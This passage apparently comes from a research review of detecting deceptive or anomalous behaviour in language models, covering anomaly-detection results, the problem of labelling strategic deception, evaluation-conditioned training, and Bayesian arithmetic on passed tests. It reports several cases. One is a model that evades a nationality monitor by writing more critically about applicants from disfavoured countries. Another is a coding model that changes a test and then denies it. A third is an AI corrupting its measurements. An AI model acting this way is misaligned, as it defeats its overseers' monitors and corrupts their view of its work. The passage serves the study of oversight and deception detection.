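The results varied greatly by task. For squaring numbers, the average AUROC was 0.96 with Mistral 7B and 0.97 with Llama 3.1 8B. For judging the sentiment of a text, it was 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Some of the other low scores should not count as failures of detection. Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on three of the tasks, so there was nothing to detect. On questions about city populations, the correct answers were almost all "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test, which alone could mislead a detector. Sentiment is the clearest failure because the models did answer differently depending on the name.

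*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to ARC's original idea. It uses influence functions to estimate how much a new output depends on the same parameters as the model's outputs on the trusted examples. This measures a shared mechanism more directly than distance between activations does. But the trusted examples still define what is normal, so a harmless new mechanism could look as suspicious as a harmful one.

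### When even the labels for deception are uncertain

Some overseers would settle for knowing whether a model is trying to mislead them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers cannot yet measure how well a detector detects this, because they lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers need to know what the model believed and wanted, as well as what is true.

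A misleading output may be a learned reflex rather than a planned deception. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may plan to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Watching whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical can help show which. The same doubt applies to a language model that learned to summarise loan applications under biased rewards. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model described applicants from disfavoured countries more critically instead. This fooled the monitor, but the model may not have planned to do so.

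Many test sets also ask a model to play a part. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reassured the President and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

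A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had trouble getting it to say otherwise. But when it was playing the MASK characters, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity. So if a researcher labels "I am Qwen" a lie because the model gives another answer elsewhere, the statement may in fact be a sincere mistake.

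Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Looking for any statement that the model believes to be false covers more cases, but still requires knowing what the model believes. Fine-tuning a model to hold a belief does not guarantee that it will hold it. Using the model's written reasoning gives clearer labels, but only for deception that the model writes down, so a detector might learn to recognise the writing rather than the deception. Smith and colleagues note that the models of 2025 could do much less without written reasoning, but that more capable models might deceive without writing anything down.

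Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act as agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it tells people. A coding model that changes a test and then claims it didn't provides better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements in a conversation. Researchers would still have to rule out a simple error or a habit that training happened to reward. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic deception, not that these detectors will fail.

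A detector that reads activations also assumes that deception leaves a consistent trace in them. A chess program based on search can repeatedly make the same kind of attack without any internal feature for it, because it calculates each move separately. If a model's deceptions arose similarly, a probe might find nothing common to all of them, even with perfect labels.

### Training with a description of the judge

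In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to get better answers from imperfect feedback by changing how the model is trained. Each training prompt describes the judge who will score the answer. After training, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training data. In the diamond example, a model that had learned to say what its judge would believe might then say what a judge with perfect information would believe.

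In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to tell a user whether the user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. About half of the answers were wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt included the judge's "suggestibility", which rose with s from 33% to 100%. Harris and colleagues set this percentage to 0 for the final test.

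Across nine training runs, the model was right 73.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 51.5 percent for a model trained without descriptions and 48.4 percent for one trained with shuffled descriptions. In six of the runs the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it kept its original tendency to agree with the user.

The reward makes this an easier problem than eliciting latent knowledge. Half the time, s was below 1, and rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it. Many judges therefore rewarded the truth, and the model only had to extend that pattern to a stricter judge. The comparison model was trained without the descriptions. Since s averaged exactly 1, rejecting wrong answers earned that model no more on average than accepting them.

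In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted texts, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses to pairs of opposing prompts were even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels and 49.4 percent with shuffled labels. The original model, given the same instruction, reached 82.0 percent, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted texts. The automated grader was closely related to the model that wrote those texts and may have favoured that model's style.

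Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might disregard the description of an ideal judge and instead infer who is really likely to score it. In both experiments, the model could probably predict what the better judge would want even before the experiment, since it could add small numbers and had some concept of unbiased writing. For a harder test, researchers could use chess positions labelled by beginners, club players and masters, then ask the model for a perfect player's verdict. They could use a strong chess program to check whether the model's answers were better than the masters' or only sounded more authoritative.

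### What a passed test is worth

An overseer who cannot check an answer can still estimate how far a test should change their confidence in it. Let p be the probability, before the test, that an extraction is right. Let a be the share of right extractions that pass and b the share of spurious ones that pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

P(right | pass) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that p is 0.3 and that right extractions pass 90 percent of the time. On cases with known answers, spurious ones pass 20 percent of the time, so a pass raises the probability to

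0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66

If spurious extractions pass more often on hard cases, the same result is worth much less:

| Share of spurious extractions that pass | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.30 |

In the last row, passing the test does not change the probability. This would happen if every spurious extraction followed human belief and the test used only settled facts, on which people are right. If right extractions still pass 90 percent of the time, a failure would lower the probability to about 0.05 in the first row and 0.07 in the second.

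The overseer doesn't know which row applies, because researchers can measure error rates only on cases with known answers. People can label those cases because they understand them, and error rates may differ on harder cases that they don't understand. Johnston and colleagues found that error rates can change a lot even between simple tasks. Someone who had measured a detector on arithmetic would have wrongly expected it to work almost perfectly on sentiment. Planted facts may also be easier to find than facts learned in ordinary training.

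Training can make the problem worse by selecting for outputs that pass the available checks. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if people keep improving their measurements, an AI system that corrupts measurements could work well for a long time, while achieving the goal is still easier than fooling the sensors, and then fail abruptly.

Adding a second test helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the rates from the known cases, passing two independent tests would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.90. But suppose that the tests share an assumption, so that 80 percent of the spurious extractions that pass one also pass the other. If right extractions still pass each test independently, the probability after two passes is

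(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.68

which is hardly more than after one.

Tests that seem different can overlap heavily. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' scores across tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another activation-based detector, and 0.99 with those of one based on sparse autoencoder features. These detectors therefore tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, though not necessarily on the same questions. Detectors based on the estimated effects of edits were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors did not improve the results.

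If an extraction has already been checked against negated questions, checking it against reworded ones would probably add little, because a representation of human belief can pass both tests. Covering the camera in the vault would be a better second test. It assumes only that the diamond does not move when nobody can see it, and it can catch a reporter that relies on what a person watching the footage would conclude.
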